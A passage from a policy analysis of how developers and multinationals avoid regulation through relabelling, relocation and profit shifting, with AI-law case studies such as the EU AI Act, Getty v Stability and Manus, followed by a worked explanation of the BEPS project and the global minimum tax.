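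When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from a computer, a federal appeals court found that the Act did not apply. The judges recognised that any recording device could now escape the royalty if the music passed through a computer first, but they thought the text was too clear to read any other way. The Act was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it, because Congress had written a wrong guess about the technology into the law. The Rio's maker probably had no need to game the definition, since its customers already kept their music on computers.

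The article's example from AI hardware is closer to gaming. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its leading chips to comply and sold the new versions there. They were still useful for training advanced models. A year later, the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to these chips and waived the usual 30-day delay before a new rule takes effect. Nvidia's workaround was legal, and the government could close the gap without new legislation from Congress.

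Standards also leave room for gaming. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act's reliance on principles makes its application uncertain. Each EU country must set up a "sandbox", a programme in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Ahern warns that if national regulators interpret the Act differently, companies may choose the most convenient programme. This is a prediction, but it shows how vague wording could lead companies to choose between regulators' interpretations instead of arguing over labels.

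Some writers would rely more on existing law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid legislation. The Hugging Face incident offers some support for relying on existing law. A coalition of 15 states led by the Iowa Attorney General said that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which can apply whether or not a model has reached the market. It is less clear that those laws fit the facts well enough for the states to win.

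The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises lawmakers to identify as precisely as possible the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Lawmakers can do this without being precise about the technology. For example, the Audio Home Recording Act would have lasted longer if it had covered any device that makes digital copies of music.

A frontier AI law could reasonably combine a precise rule, from which most developers can tell whether they have duties, with a power for the regulator to designate a model that falls outside the rule but poses the same risk. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also recommends regular reviews and a clause that states the law's purpose and requires courts to interpret every provision in light of it. Such a clause could help a court decide whether a relabelled model was "designed for generality". It probably would not have saved the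 Audio Home Recording Act, which explicitly excluded hard drives, and the article concedes there is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work.

### A test for draft wording

For each term in a definition or exemption, a drafter can ask whether a developer could change the label without changing the risk. If so, the term should refer to a fact that is harder to change or easier to check.

| Wording | How the label could change | Possible replacement |
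|---|---|---|
| A model "designed for generality" (New York's RAISE Act) | Sell the same model as a programming tool | A model able to do a wide range of tasks, however the developer markets it |
| A score that outweighs every other criterion (Local Law 144) | Cut its weight from 40% to 30% | Any tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| "Sole purpose" of research (EU AI Act) | Describe product development as research | Research, until a model or data set from it enters a product |
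| Intended purpose (EU AI Act) | Leave a common use out of the description | Intended purpose and any use the provider knows to be common |
| Access mainly for evaluation (SB 53) | Call a public release experimental | Access for a limited number of named testers |
| Placing on the market (EU AI Act) | Keep the model inside the company | Running a model above the compute threshold |

The replacements are broader, so some of them will cover harmless cases. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience is a tool that ranks them, and the city would need to exempt it without reopening the gap. It could list a few exempt simple methods and let the agency add to the list. Before finalizing the text, the drafter could also ask a lawyer who normally advises developers to write the best argument that a client's model falls outside the text's scope.

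## Deciding which developers a rule reaches when work can move abroad

Even a law with broad definitions applies only to developers with some connection to its territory. A developer that meets the definitions might still try to avoid the law by training its model in another country, moving the company there, or no longer selling where the law applies. Whether any of these works depends on which territorial connection the law requires.

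### Three links and three moves

A law can apply to developers that train models in its territory, have their headquarters or another establishment there, or make products that people buy or use there. Suppose the hypothetical company has its headquarters, data centre and some of its customers in one country, and changes one of these at a time.

| Territorial link | Moving the data centre abroad | Moving headquarters abroad | Withdrawing the product |
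|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Escapes, for models trained after the move | No effect | No effect |
| Place of establishment | No effect | Escapes, if no branch or subsidiary stays behind | No effect |
| Place of sale or use | No effect | No effect | Escapes, if people there really stop using it |

Each move removes only one link. If any one of the three links is enough for the law to apply, a company has to make all three moves to escape it. If the law requires both local training and local sales, removing either link is enough. New York's law joins its links with "or", which is the safer choice.

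The moves also differ in cost. A company can rent chips in another country without its customers noticing, but if it withdraws its product from a country, it loses the revenue from customers there. The sales link is therefore usually the hardest to escape, though it is weaker in a small market. Suppose that half of the company's $700 million in sales is profit and that compliance costs $5 million a year. The company would stay in a country that accounts for 20% of its sales, and so $70 million of profit, but it might leave one that accounts for 1%, or $3.5 million of profit.

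### How the EU AI Act follows the market

The EU AI Act's Article 2 covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers deployers in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if people use their system's output in the EU.

The output clause deals with outsourcing. Recital 22 of the AI Act describes an operator in the EU that hires a company abroad to do work using a high-risk AI system. The foreign company could process data sent from the EU and return the results without selling the system in the EU. Without the clause, a European bank could avoid the Act by having its loan applicants scored overseas.

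Some scholars see these provisions as an attempt to end arbitrage by location, but Yew and colleagues, who report this view, argue that similar opportunities remain. The wording of the provisions leaves several gaps.

The output clause refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. Suppose a company trains a model in France with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it only in Brazil. It has not placed the model on the EU market, so the duties for models with systemic risk apparently do not apply, even though the weights are in a French data centre where someone could steal them. A drafter worried about theft or loss of control should make the rule also cover models trained in the jurisdiction, wherever they are sold.

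The article and the recital also differ in wording. Article 2 applies where the output "is used" in the EU, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. A foreign provider whose customer forwards an AI-generated report to a colleague in Madrid might be covered under the first wording but not the second. A drafter could cover any use that the provider knew about or should have expected, which would be harder for the provider to deny than an intention.

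Rules that reach foreign developers through their links to a market are less useful when a model causes harm there without being sold there. If a criminal in one foreign country uses a model developed in another to attack a European hospital, a court might struggle to find that anyone used the model's output in the EU. Even if it did, the developer might have no staff or assets there for a regulator to act against. The Act requires many foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company that does no business there has little reason to obey. Enforcing the Act against such a developer requires its home government's cooperation, which is one argument for shared minimum rules.

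### When the place of training decided a claim

British copyright law shows how a rule that depends on where a model is trained can fail to reach its developer. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, a company registered in the UK, for copying its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny the copying but argued that none of it had taken place in the UK, and British copyright covers only acts done there.

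Getty had no direct evidence of where the training took place. According to Bird & Bird's *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, Getty inferred the location from facts such as Stability's British registration and its UK developers. That was enough for the claim to survive an attempt to dismiss it in 2023. Seven weeks before the trial, Getty tried to add a 28-page account of the training, and the judge agreed with Stability that this came very late.

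Stability's witnesses testified that all the training had run on cloud servers outside the UK. Getty dropped its claim over the training, so the High Court's judgment of November 4, 2025, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, did not decide it. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* adds that Stability's limited records made it hard to work out what happened where. Nothing suggests that Stability chose foreign servers to avoid British copyright, since most of the development took place in the United States, where Getty has brought a separate case.

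Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on something closer to a market link. It argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the UK. The judge rejected this because the model does not store the photographs. Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal. The claim failed on a definition written for other objects, so a drafter who changes the territorial link should check that the other terms still fit a model.

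The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi for training on its reports. OpenAI cited the Getty case and objected that its servers were abroad, but the Delhi High Court rejected that objection on July 24, 2026. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the court treated storage in the United States as the last step in a process that included access to ANI's work from India and answers to Indian users. The court said that accepting OpenAI's argument would "lead to evasion of Indian copyright law" by companies that moved that last step abroad.

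The ruling settles only that the court may hear the case. The court refused ANI's request for temporary measures against OpenAI, and the main suit is still pending. A legislature can avoid this dispute by stating that its rule covers training abroad when the developer offers the model locally. If the rule still depends on where training takes place, the legislature should require developers to record the location of each run, and presume that any run without records was local.

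### Changing the contract and moving the company

In the best-documented case of a company using a territorial link to narrow a technology law's reach, the company changed its user contracts and didn't need a new building. Reuters reported in April 2018 that Facebook was changing which of its companies most users had a contract with. Users outside the United States and Canada had agreed to terms with its Irish subsidiary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to apply from May 25, covers companies established in the EU even when their users live elsewhere.

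Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to contracts with its American parent, which took them outside the GDPR. European users stayed with the Irish company. Facebook said it offered the same privacy controls everywhere and that the change had no tax implications. But the users who moved lost the legal right to those protections, and Facebook avoided the risk of European fines over their data. This avoidance was lawful and required little more than new terms of service.

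The EU had limited reason to object, because its law was mainly meant to protect people in Europe. The same move would weaken a law against catastrophic risk more, because the harm can cross borders. Such a law should therefore apply regardless of which subsidiary signs the contract.

Manus is a start-up whose software agent carries out long tasks with little supervision. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022. After the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in May 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and relocated to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that incorporating in Singapore let the company bypass American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. The Turkish newspaper Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* adds that Manus gained access to models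 from OpenAI and Anthropic. This was jurisdiction shopping, but the rules involved concerned investment and technology exports, not AI safety.

Meta announced on December 29, 2025, that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion or more. On April 27, 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered the parties to cancel the deal. According to *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (Lim, 2026), Beijing feared that promising AI companies would leave and take technology and talent to the United States. Manus resumed independent operations on September 1, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

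Beijing relied on where the technology originated, a link the table doesn't include. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains that China treats technology developed there by local teams as a domestic asset, wherever the holding company is registered. A company can't remove this link by moving later, because the move doesn't change where the technology was developed.

China also had practical leverage. Accounts differ on how much of Manus was still in the country. China Money Network says Manus's offices there had closed, Global Times says it kept core technical staff there, and IBTimes UK, citing the New York Times, says it had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale. China had also reportedly barred two co-founders from leaving, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Singapore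 did not resist, and one of its ministers said in July that a company's home government decides whether it may relocate, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

An AI safety law could use a mild version of this link by continuing to cover any model trained in the territory, even after the developer leaves. The harsher version may lead some founders to start elsewhere. Duncan Clark, a consultant quoted by IBTimes UK, said founders now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

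### Threats to leave Europe and products withheld

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and in September it announced an office in Dublin. If legislators had weakened the bill in those two days, they would have done so to prevent a departure that did not happen.

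Some companies did withhold products, as these announcements from 2024 show.

| Product | Withheld from the EU | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | June 2024 | The Digital Markets Act's rules on working with competitors' products | Reached EU iPhones in March 2025 |
| Meta AI, a chatbot | June 2024 | A request from Ireland's data protection regulator to delay training on users' posts | Launched in a limited form in March 2025 |
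| Meta's Llama models that process images | July 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation | The licence of September 2024 excluded developers based in the EU |

The companies had legal motives, but none of these decisions responded to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began only in August 2025. Apple may also have wanted to pressure the Commission. Two of the three products arrived within a year, so "delayed" is more accurate than "withdrawn" for those two.

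The Llama licence matters more to a drafter because Meta withdrew only partially. The restriction did not apply to end users of products that contained the models, so an American company could build an application on Llama and sell it in Europe, while Meta could say that it had not offered the model there.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, the company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. The duties then fall on a company that probably knows little about the model, as with the employer that ranks applicants with an office tool. A drafter could leave the duties with the original developer whenever it allows the model to be used in the territory through other companies' products.

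A developer can publish a model's weights on the internet under a licence that excludes one country, but people there can still copy them, so the exclusion removes very little of that country's risk. The law could treat open publication as making the model available everywhere.

### How governments and companies respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model these cases as a sequence of decisions. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses whether to comply or "evade", which in their model includes lawful avoidance. The government then decides whether to tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that still finds compliance too expensive can withdraw from the market.

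China's response to Manus fits the third step, because the government extended its reach after the company had moved. In the Delhi case, a court did something similar without new legislation. The EU took this step in advance by writing the output clause into the AI Act. It tolerated Facebook's change to its contracts.

The model puts choices in order but does not predict how often companies make each one. It is useful to a drafter because it takes into account how hard the government's next move would be. Companies are more likely to comply when they expect the government to close any gap they find, even if it has not done so yet. If a regulator lacks the staff or political support to pursue foreign companies, some firms may comply while others ignore the rule, which puts the compliant firms at a disadvantage.

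*AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) argues that countries compete for investment and may relax their rules to attract it. It describes governments as facing a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies can exploit differences between legal systems if a country tolerates them, but may have to build separate products or leave if the country insists on its own rules everywhere.

Harmonisation would avoid both problems, but Lancieri and colleagues doubt that it will happen soon. International agreements take a long time to reach, especially where national security or social values are involved, and AI involves both. Competition authorities aligned their merger rules because companies and governments feared that one country could block an international deal, but even that cooperation is weakening as governments pursue industrial policy. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic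 fragmentation", in which countries keep control of matters such as computing infrastructure and training data and cooperate where it benefits them. Groups of like-minded countries might still agree on common rules.

They also doubt that Europe's rules will spread without an agreement. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 signalled light regulation, which they think may encourage companies to move operations to the United States. They see the delays by Meta and Apple as a sign that companies may keep products out of Europe instead of applying European rules worldwide.

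### The case for a Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules through the market the "Brussels effect". Companies follow the rules because they won't give up European customers, and they sometimes apply them everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Other governments may also copy the EU's laws.

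Suppose the hypothetical company makes $70 million a year in profit in the EU and $280 million elsewhere, and a separate European version costs $30 million a year to maintain. Following the first EU rule costs $20 million, and selling the European version everywhere would lose 4% of the profit earned elsewhere, or about $11 million. The second rule costs the same to follow but requires removing a popular feature, which raises that loss to 20%, or $56 million. The third also requires removing the feature and costs $45 million to follow.

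| EU rule | European version everywhere | Separate European version | Leaving the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, and customers hardly notice | $31 million | $50 million | $70 million |
| Removes a popular feature | $76 million | $50 million | $70 million |
| Removes the feature and costs more to follow | $101 million | $75 million | $70 million |

The company applies the first rule worldwide, follows the second only in Europe, and leaves the European market because of the third. All the figures are invented, but they show why one of a market's rules can be adopted worldwide while another leads companies to withdraw products.

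For AI, the cost of a second version depends on what the rule requires. A developer is unlikely to repeat a $500 million training run for one region, so rules on how it trains, tests or secures a model are likely to affect the model everywhere. But it can easily switch off a feature in Europe or launch it there later. Most of the products in the table of delays could be withheld or postponed in this way, so they are weaker evidence against a Brussels effect for safety duties than Lancieri and colleagues suggest. Apple and Meta also later launched products in Europe that they had held back.

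Their point about American pressure is stronger, because the effect depends on the EU keeping and enforcing its rules, and a hostile foreign government can make both harder. A drafter in a large market can reasonably expect most developers to stay and comply with testing and reporting duties. In a small market, copying the wording of a larger market's law is probably safer, because developers then have little extra to do.

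### How often strict rules drive firms abroad

There is too little experience with AI laws to say how many developers would relocate. For decades, economists have studied a similar prediction that strict environmental rules drive factories to countries with weaker ones. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a research review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that strict rules could reduce trade, employment and productivity and affect where companies put new plants, but that the effects were small and concentrated in polluting, energy-intensive industries. Transport costs, access to customers and the quality of local workers mattered more.

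Some individual estimates are large enough to matter. Rema Hanna found that American multinationals facing stricter air pollution rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. But in a study of trade, Sato and Dechezleprêtre estimated that when the gap in energy prices between two countries widened by 10%, imports rose by only about 0.2%.

These rules mostly apply where a factory operates, so a company can escape them by moving production and still sell to the same customers. Developers cannot escape AI laws based on sales this way, so the modest effects are reassuring for those laws. They are less reassuring for laws based on where a model is trained, because a developer can book chips in another country for its next training run, while a steelworks takes years to replace. Training also uses a lot of energy, which makes it more like the industries where the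 effects were largest.

Developers have strong reasons unrelated to AI law to train models abroad. They need large amounts of electricity, chips that export controls allow them to use, and sites where they can build quickly. Many governments also offer tax relief. A new data centre in the Gulf is therefore weak evidence of gaming. It would be stronger evidence if a developer moved only the training runs above a threshold, or moved to a place where computing cost more just before a law took effect.

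Facebook's change of contracts was more like profit shifting, in which companies move income on paper but leave most of the business where it was, than like relocating a factory. Drafters should expect AI developers to try paper moves first. The law could cover any developer that trains a covered model in the territory, has an establishment there that helps develop it, or makes it available to people there, directly or through another company. To avoid duplicate work, regulators could accept a report prepared for another jurisdiction if it contains the information the law requires.

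## How governments answered profit shifting: the BEPS project and the global minimum tax

Governments first responded to profit shifting, the movement of income on paper to low-tax countries, by negotiating common rules from 2013 to tie profits more closely to real activity. They also made large companies report where they earn money and pay tax. These measures left low tax rates in place, so in 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% wherever they operate.

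### How a royalty moves profit

Suppose a software company has its headquarters in one country, its customers in a second and a small subsidiary in a third. The subsidiary owns the copyright in the software. For every copy sold, the company's sales business pays the subsidiary a royalty and deducts the royalty from its taxable profit. The customers' country taxes profit at 25%, and the subsidiary's country taxes it at 3%. If the royalties leave the subsidiary with a profit of $100 million a year, the group pays $3 million in tax on it instead of $25 million, saving $22 million a year without moving its programmers or customers.

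The traditional defence against profit shifting is the arm's-length rule, which requires related companies to charge each other market prices. It works for coffee beans but poorly for a copyright that nobody else sells, because the tax inspector has to guess what an unrelated buyer would have paid, and the company knows the product better.

Economists disagree about how much profit companies shift. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside the parent company's country, or about $616 billion, to tax havens in 2015. American multinationals shifted more than half of these profits, and those from other countries shifted about a quarter.

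The estimate comes from comparing profits with wages. Local firms in tax havens made 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar they paid in wages, much like firms elsewhere, while foreign-owned firms in Ireland reported $8. Not all of that gap is due to profit shifting, because foreign firms may own more equipment or do more research. But Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in capital could explain at most a tenth of it. They got a similar total with a separate method, by looking for unusually large royalties, management fees and interest payments flowing into havens.

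The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objects that such estimates use data that overstate income in tax havens. It says companies report only about 8% of US corporate profits there. The two figures are closer than they look because they are shares of different totals. A company that reports profits of $800 million at home and $200 million abroad, including $80 million in a haven, has 8% of its total profits in the haven but 40% of its foreign profits.

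Cato may still be right that the data exaggerate the problem. The Tax Foundation, another American think tank, objected instead that an earlier version of the estimate confused tax competition among developed countries with tax evasion. Most profit shifting is indeed avoidance rather than evasion, but the customers' country loses the same revenue either way. Tørsløv and colleagues also cite research on British tax data, which found that foreign multinationals shifted about half of their British profits out of the country between 2000 and 2014.

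### The 15 actions and the peer reviews

In 2013, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 group of large economies began a project against "base erosion and profit shifting", or BEPS. They published the final versions of its 15 actions in October 2015. Some revise earlier guidance. For instance, a subsidiary that only holds the legal title to a copyright, while other parts of the group develop and manage it, should now keep little of the income. Others, such as limits on deducting interest, are largely recommendations that countries can ignore.

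Four of the actions contain minimum standards. Every member of the Inclusive Framework, the wider group of 147 countries and territories that now runs the project, has promised to meet them.

| Action | Problem | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Special low rates for income that moves easily, such as royalties | Whether a company must do real work in the country to get the rate, and whether the tax authority shares its private rulings with other countries |
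| 6 | Companies that route payments through a country only for its tax treaties | Whether the country's treaties deny benefits to such companies |
| 13 | Tax authorities that cannot see a group's worldwide business | Whether the country collects country-by-country reports and exchanges them |
| 14 | Two countries that tax the same profit | Whether the country settles such disputes, and how long it takes |

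Action 5 applies to the royalty example. Many countries offered a low rate on income from patents or software, no matter where the company had done the research. The new standard limits the low rate to a share of that income, roughly in proportion to the company's own research spending. If the subsidiary bought a finished program from its parent and did none of the development, none of the royalty qualifies. The standard covers only special tax regimes, so it doesn't stop a country from taxing all profits at 3%.

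Officials from member countries review each other's laws and practice, and the OECD publishes the results with recommendations for each country. There is no fine for ignoring the recommendations, but the EU considers the standards when it decides which countries to put on its tax blacklist. Reviewers are probably better at finding out whether a country has passed a law than whether its inspectors use it.

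### What the reports changed

Since 2016, groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million have had to file country-by-country reports, which list their revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets in each country where they operate. The tax authority in the customers' country can see, for example, that the software company made $100 million in a country where it employs 30 people. That gives an inspector a reason to examine the royalty, though it does not prove that the royalty was too high.

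The revenue threshold also lets researchers compare groups that must report with slightly smaller ones that don't have to. *Tax Compliance of Multinationals and Industry Concentration in the European Union* (2025) makes this comparison and describes the reports as a deterrent to aggressive tax strategies. It cites an earlier study by Preetha Joshi, which found that effective tax rates rose by one or two percentage points among the groups that had to report, but found only limited evidence that they shifted less profit.

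Worldwide, however, Wier and Zucman found in later work that the share of multinational profits shifted to havens stayed at around 37% from 2015 to 2019, while governments were putting the BEPS actions into effect. Michel (2026), a critic of the OECD, says in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that profit shifting declined over the past decade. He cites an analysis by Cato, where he directs tax policy studies. Both sides could accept that the reports raised some companies' tax bills a little, but they disagree about whether much shifting was left for a minimum tax to stop.

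Some groups appear to have avoided the reports by staying just below the €750 million revenue threshold. Company accounts show more groups there than expected. Economists have found the same bunching around other size limits, but here a duty to disclose was enough to cause it, before any extra tax depended on the threshold. The accounts covered only about half of the groups concerned, so the true number of groups avoiding the reports may be about twice as high. That would still be small compared with the thousands of groups that report.

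### The minimum tax, step by step

The 2021 agreement has two parts, known as pillars. Pillar One would give countries new rights to tax some of the profits of a few very large multinationals, but it has not taken effect. Pillar Two is the global minimum tax, which the first countries began applying in 2024.

A group is covered if its worldwide revenue was at least €750 million in two of the previous four years, the threshold already used for the reports. Because the test counts the whole group's revenue over several years, a group that is normally above the threshold remains covered even if it splits a subsidiary or has a single year of low revenue.

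The group then works out its effective tax rate in each country by dividing the tax that all its companies there owe by the profit they make there. The profit figure starts from the accounts prepared for investors, with adjustments, so a country can't hide a low rate by exempting half of a company's profit. If the rate is below 15%, the group owes a top-up tax:

top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − excluded profit)

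The global minimum tax excludes profit equal to a percentage of a group's payroll and tangible assets in each country. This exempts a modest return on real activity, such as running a factory or an office, from the top-up tax. The percentages started higher but fall every year until 2033, when they reach 5% for both payroll and assets.

Suppose the software company's subsidiary has a payroll of $20 million and tangible assets of $40 million. The company's effective rate in the low-tax country is 3%, so the top-up rate is 12%.

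| $ million | Exclusions in 2026 | Exclusions from 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Excluded for payroll | 1.88 (9.4%) | 1.00 (5%) |
| Excluded for assets | 2.96 (7.4%) | 2.00 (5%) |
| Profit subject to the top-up | 95.16 | 97.00 |
| Top-up tax at 12% | 11.42 | 11.64 |
| Saving left, out of 22 | 10.58 | 10.36 |

The minimum tax therefore removes a little over half of what the company gained by shifting its profit. The company keeps the rest because the customers' country taxes profit at 25%, while the minimum is only 15%. A company with $10 million a year to gain will still pay lawyers to arrange its royalties, but some arrangements that were only just worthwhile before will no longer be worth setting up.

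### Who collects the top-up tax

Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Package* describes the order in which countries can collect the tax. The low-tax country collects the $11.64 million first if it has adopted a domestic top-up tax that meets the OECD's conditions. If it has not, the parent company's country collects it under the "income inclusion rule". If that country has not adopted the rule, other countries where the group operates can collect under the "undertaxed profits rule", dividing the amount based on each country's share of the group's employees and tangible assets. In the example, this would be the customers' country.

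The company owes the same amount whichever country collects it, so a low-tax country that refuses to take part no longer helps the company and gives up the top-up revenue. If the country collected the top-up itself, its revenue from the subsidiary would rise from $3 million to $14.64 million.

Ireland has taken this offer. It long attracted multinationals with a 12.5% rate, and it now collects 15% from groups above the threshold. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that the government expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. Smaller companies still pay 12.5%. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) studies how havens can keep using low tax rates to compete for firms below the threshold.

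Low-tax countries can lose revenue under the minimum tax, because companies shift less profit to them. In the model in *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition* (Chen and Sun, 2024), a small low-tax country loses revenue in the short run if shifting profit is cheap, and gains if it is expensive. But refusing to charge the top-up tax would not bring the lost profit back once other countries are ready to collect it.

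### Whether the arrangement holds together

In *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, Cui (2024) disputes the expectation of many politicians and tax advisers that once a "critical mass" of countries had adopted the tax, the rest would follow out of self-interest. The argument assumes that governments want to maximise national income, which includes the profits of a country's companies as well as its tax revenue.

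In the example, if the parent's country adopts the income inclusion rule and the low-tax country does nothing, a domestic company pays $11.64 million to the domestic treasury, and the country as a whole is no poorer. If the low-tax country then adopts its own top-up tax, the $11.64 million goes abroad, and the parent's country would have been better off not adopting the rule. Cui concludes that multinationals' home countries will probably suffer deep losses, that most would gain by withdrawing, and that the system may unravel. Withdrawals would also weaken the low-tax country's reason to collect the tax, which depends on another country being ready to collect it instead.

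This calculation leaves out the tax revenue that the customers' country recovers when companies shift less profit. Most large economies are home to some multinationals and have customers of others, so they both lose and gain. The net effect depends on how much profit shifting the tax prevents.

Adoption has so far gone further than Cui's argument suggests. At the start of 2024, 25 countries had final laws for all or part of the tax, and by July 2026 more than 60 countries and territories had adopted it, according to Leigh Thomas of Reuters. Australia, Brazil and Indonesia, which Cui listed among the countries holding back, have since adopted at least parts of it. But an EU directive required all 27 member states to act, so their adoption is weaker evidence of national self-interest. Cui was also writing about the long run, and the country with the most to lose by Cui's reasoning has pulled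 out.

### The exemption for American groups

The United States supported the agreement in 2021 but never adopted the tax. Negotiators had designed the undertaxed profits rule to let other countries tax a group whose home government won't. American politicians regarded the rule as a foreign tax on American profits.

President Trump declared on January 20, 2025, that the agreement had no force in the United States. In May, a bill in Congress proposed a retaliatory tax, section 899, on companies and investors from countries with the undertaxed profits rule. On June 28, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent, and Congress dropped section 899. Vella (2025), in *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation*, thinks it is too simple to call this a capitulation, because the other governments were in a difficult position and the United States already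 had its own minimum tax on foreign profits.

The Inclusive Framework adopted the exemption on January 5, 2026, as part of a "side-by-side" package. From the 2026 financial year, American groups can choose to owe nothing under the income inclusion rule or the undertaxed profits rule. They still owe any domestic top-up tax in the countries where they operate and must follow the full rules for 2024 and 2025. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* notes that only the United States has qualified so far.

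The American tax is easier to satisfy in one respect, because it pools a group's foreign profits instead of testing each country separately. Suppose an American group makes $100 million in a country that taxes it at 3% and another $100 million in a country that taxes it at 25%. Its average rate is 14%. Leaving aside exclusions, a 15% minimum would add $12 million in tax if applied country by country, but only $2 million if applied to the pool. The actual American rate and credits differ from this example, but pooling can reduce the tax in the same way.

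Pooling also changes a low-tax country's incentives. For a group with a European parent, a domestic top-up tax only determines which government gets the money, but for the American group it raises the total bill from $2 million to $12 million. A low-tax country therefore has some reason to drop the tax to attract American companies, though it would lose the revenue from other companies. Vella raised this possibility in 2025. To limit the risk, the package includes a review, probably by 2029, of whether the exemption is distorting competition.

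Companies might also respond by moving their parent company to the United States. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* says it remains to be seen whether any will, and there is no documented case of a group doing it for this reason. The rest of the system has survived. The United Kingdom and the European Commission moved quickly to apply the package, and the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* reported in September 2026 that several other countries had gone ahead with the tax.

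### Competition through credits and factories

A country that can no longer attract companies with a low tax rate can still return money to them in other ways, such as cash grants. Suppose it taxes a profit of $100 million at 15% and wants to give the company $10 million back. An ordinary tax credit would cut the company's tax to $5 million and its effective rate to 5%, so the company would owe the full $10 million in minimum tax (ignoring exclusions). A cash grant would instead count as income, raising the company's profit to $110 million and the tax due at 15% to $16.5 million. The company has already paid $15 million, so it would owe a top-up of $1.5 million and keep $8.5 million of the grant.

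The rules treat certain tax credits like grants if the government pays out in cash any amount that exceeds the company's tax. The January 2026 package went further by protecting some credits tied to real spending, including the American research credit when subsidiaries of foreign groups claim it. Governments therefore still have considerable room to compete for research centres and factories, although grants cost them cash and are more visible to voters than a low tax rate.

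Kern (2025) argues in *The Hole in the Global Minimum Tax* that the minimum tax could make this competition worse because profit shifting has acted as a "safety valve". While companies could cut their tax bills on paper, they had little reason to move factories to low-tax countries, and governments had little hope of attracting factories with tax cuts. Limiting profit shifting gives companies a stronger reason to move factories and governments a stronger reason to cut taxes to attract them.

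In the example, moving $100 million of profit to the low-tax country saved $22 million before the minimum tax, whether the company moved a copyright or a factory, so moving the copyright was the obvious choice. Suppose the factory has a payroll of $200 million and assets of $400 million, each ten times the subsidiary's. At the long-run rates, $30 million of the factory's profit is excluded, the top-up tax is $8.4 million, and the company saves $13.6 million. That is $3.24 million a year more than it would save by moving the copyright. The difference will seldom pay for relocating a factory, but it may influence where a company builds its next one.

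Kern worries most about how governments will respond. A country that cuts its general tax rate to keep mobile factories also gives up tax on supermarkets, mines and other businesses that would stay anyway. Whether the minimum tax does more good than harm then depends on how the amount of profit subject to it compares with the amount that would not move in response to tax differences. Kern's evidence suggests that the second amount is larger, though he calls it only "suggestive". He would prefer to bring more profit under the tax. If that proves impossible, he would lower the minimum rate or let companies pool their foreign taxes. If he is right, the American exemption may do less harm than its critics fear, because pooling lets companies keep some profit in low-tax countries, which gives governments less reason to cut their general rates.

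Kern's prediction will take years to test, because governments change tax rates slowly. A partial test would be to check whether countries cut their general rates faster after adopting the minimum tax.

### Results from the first year

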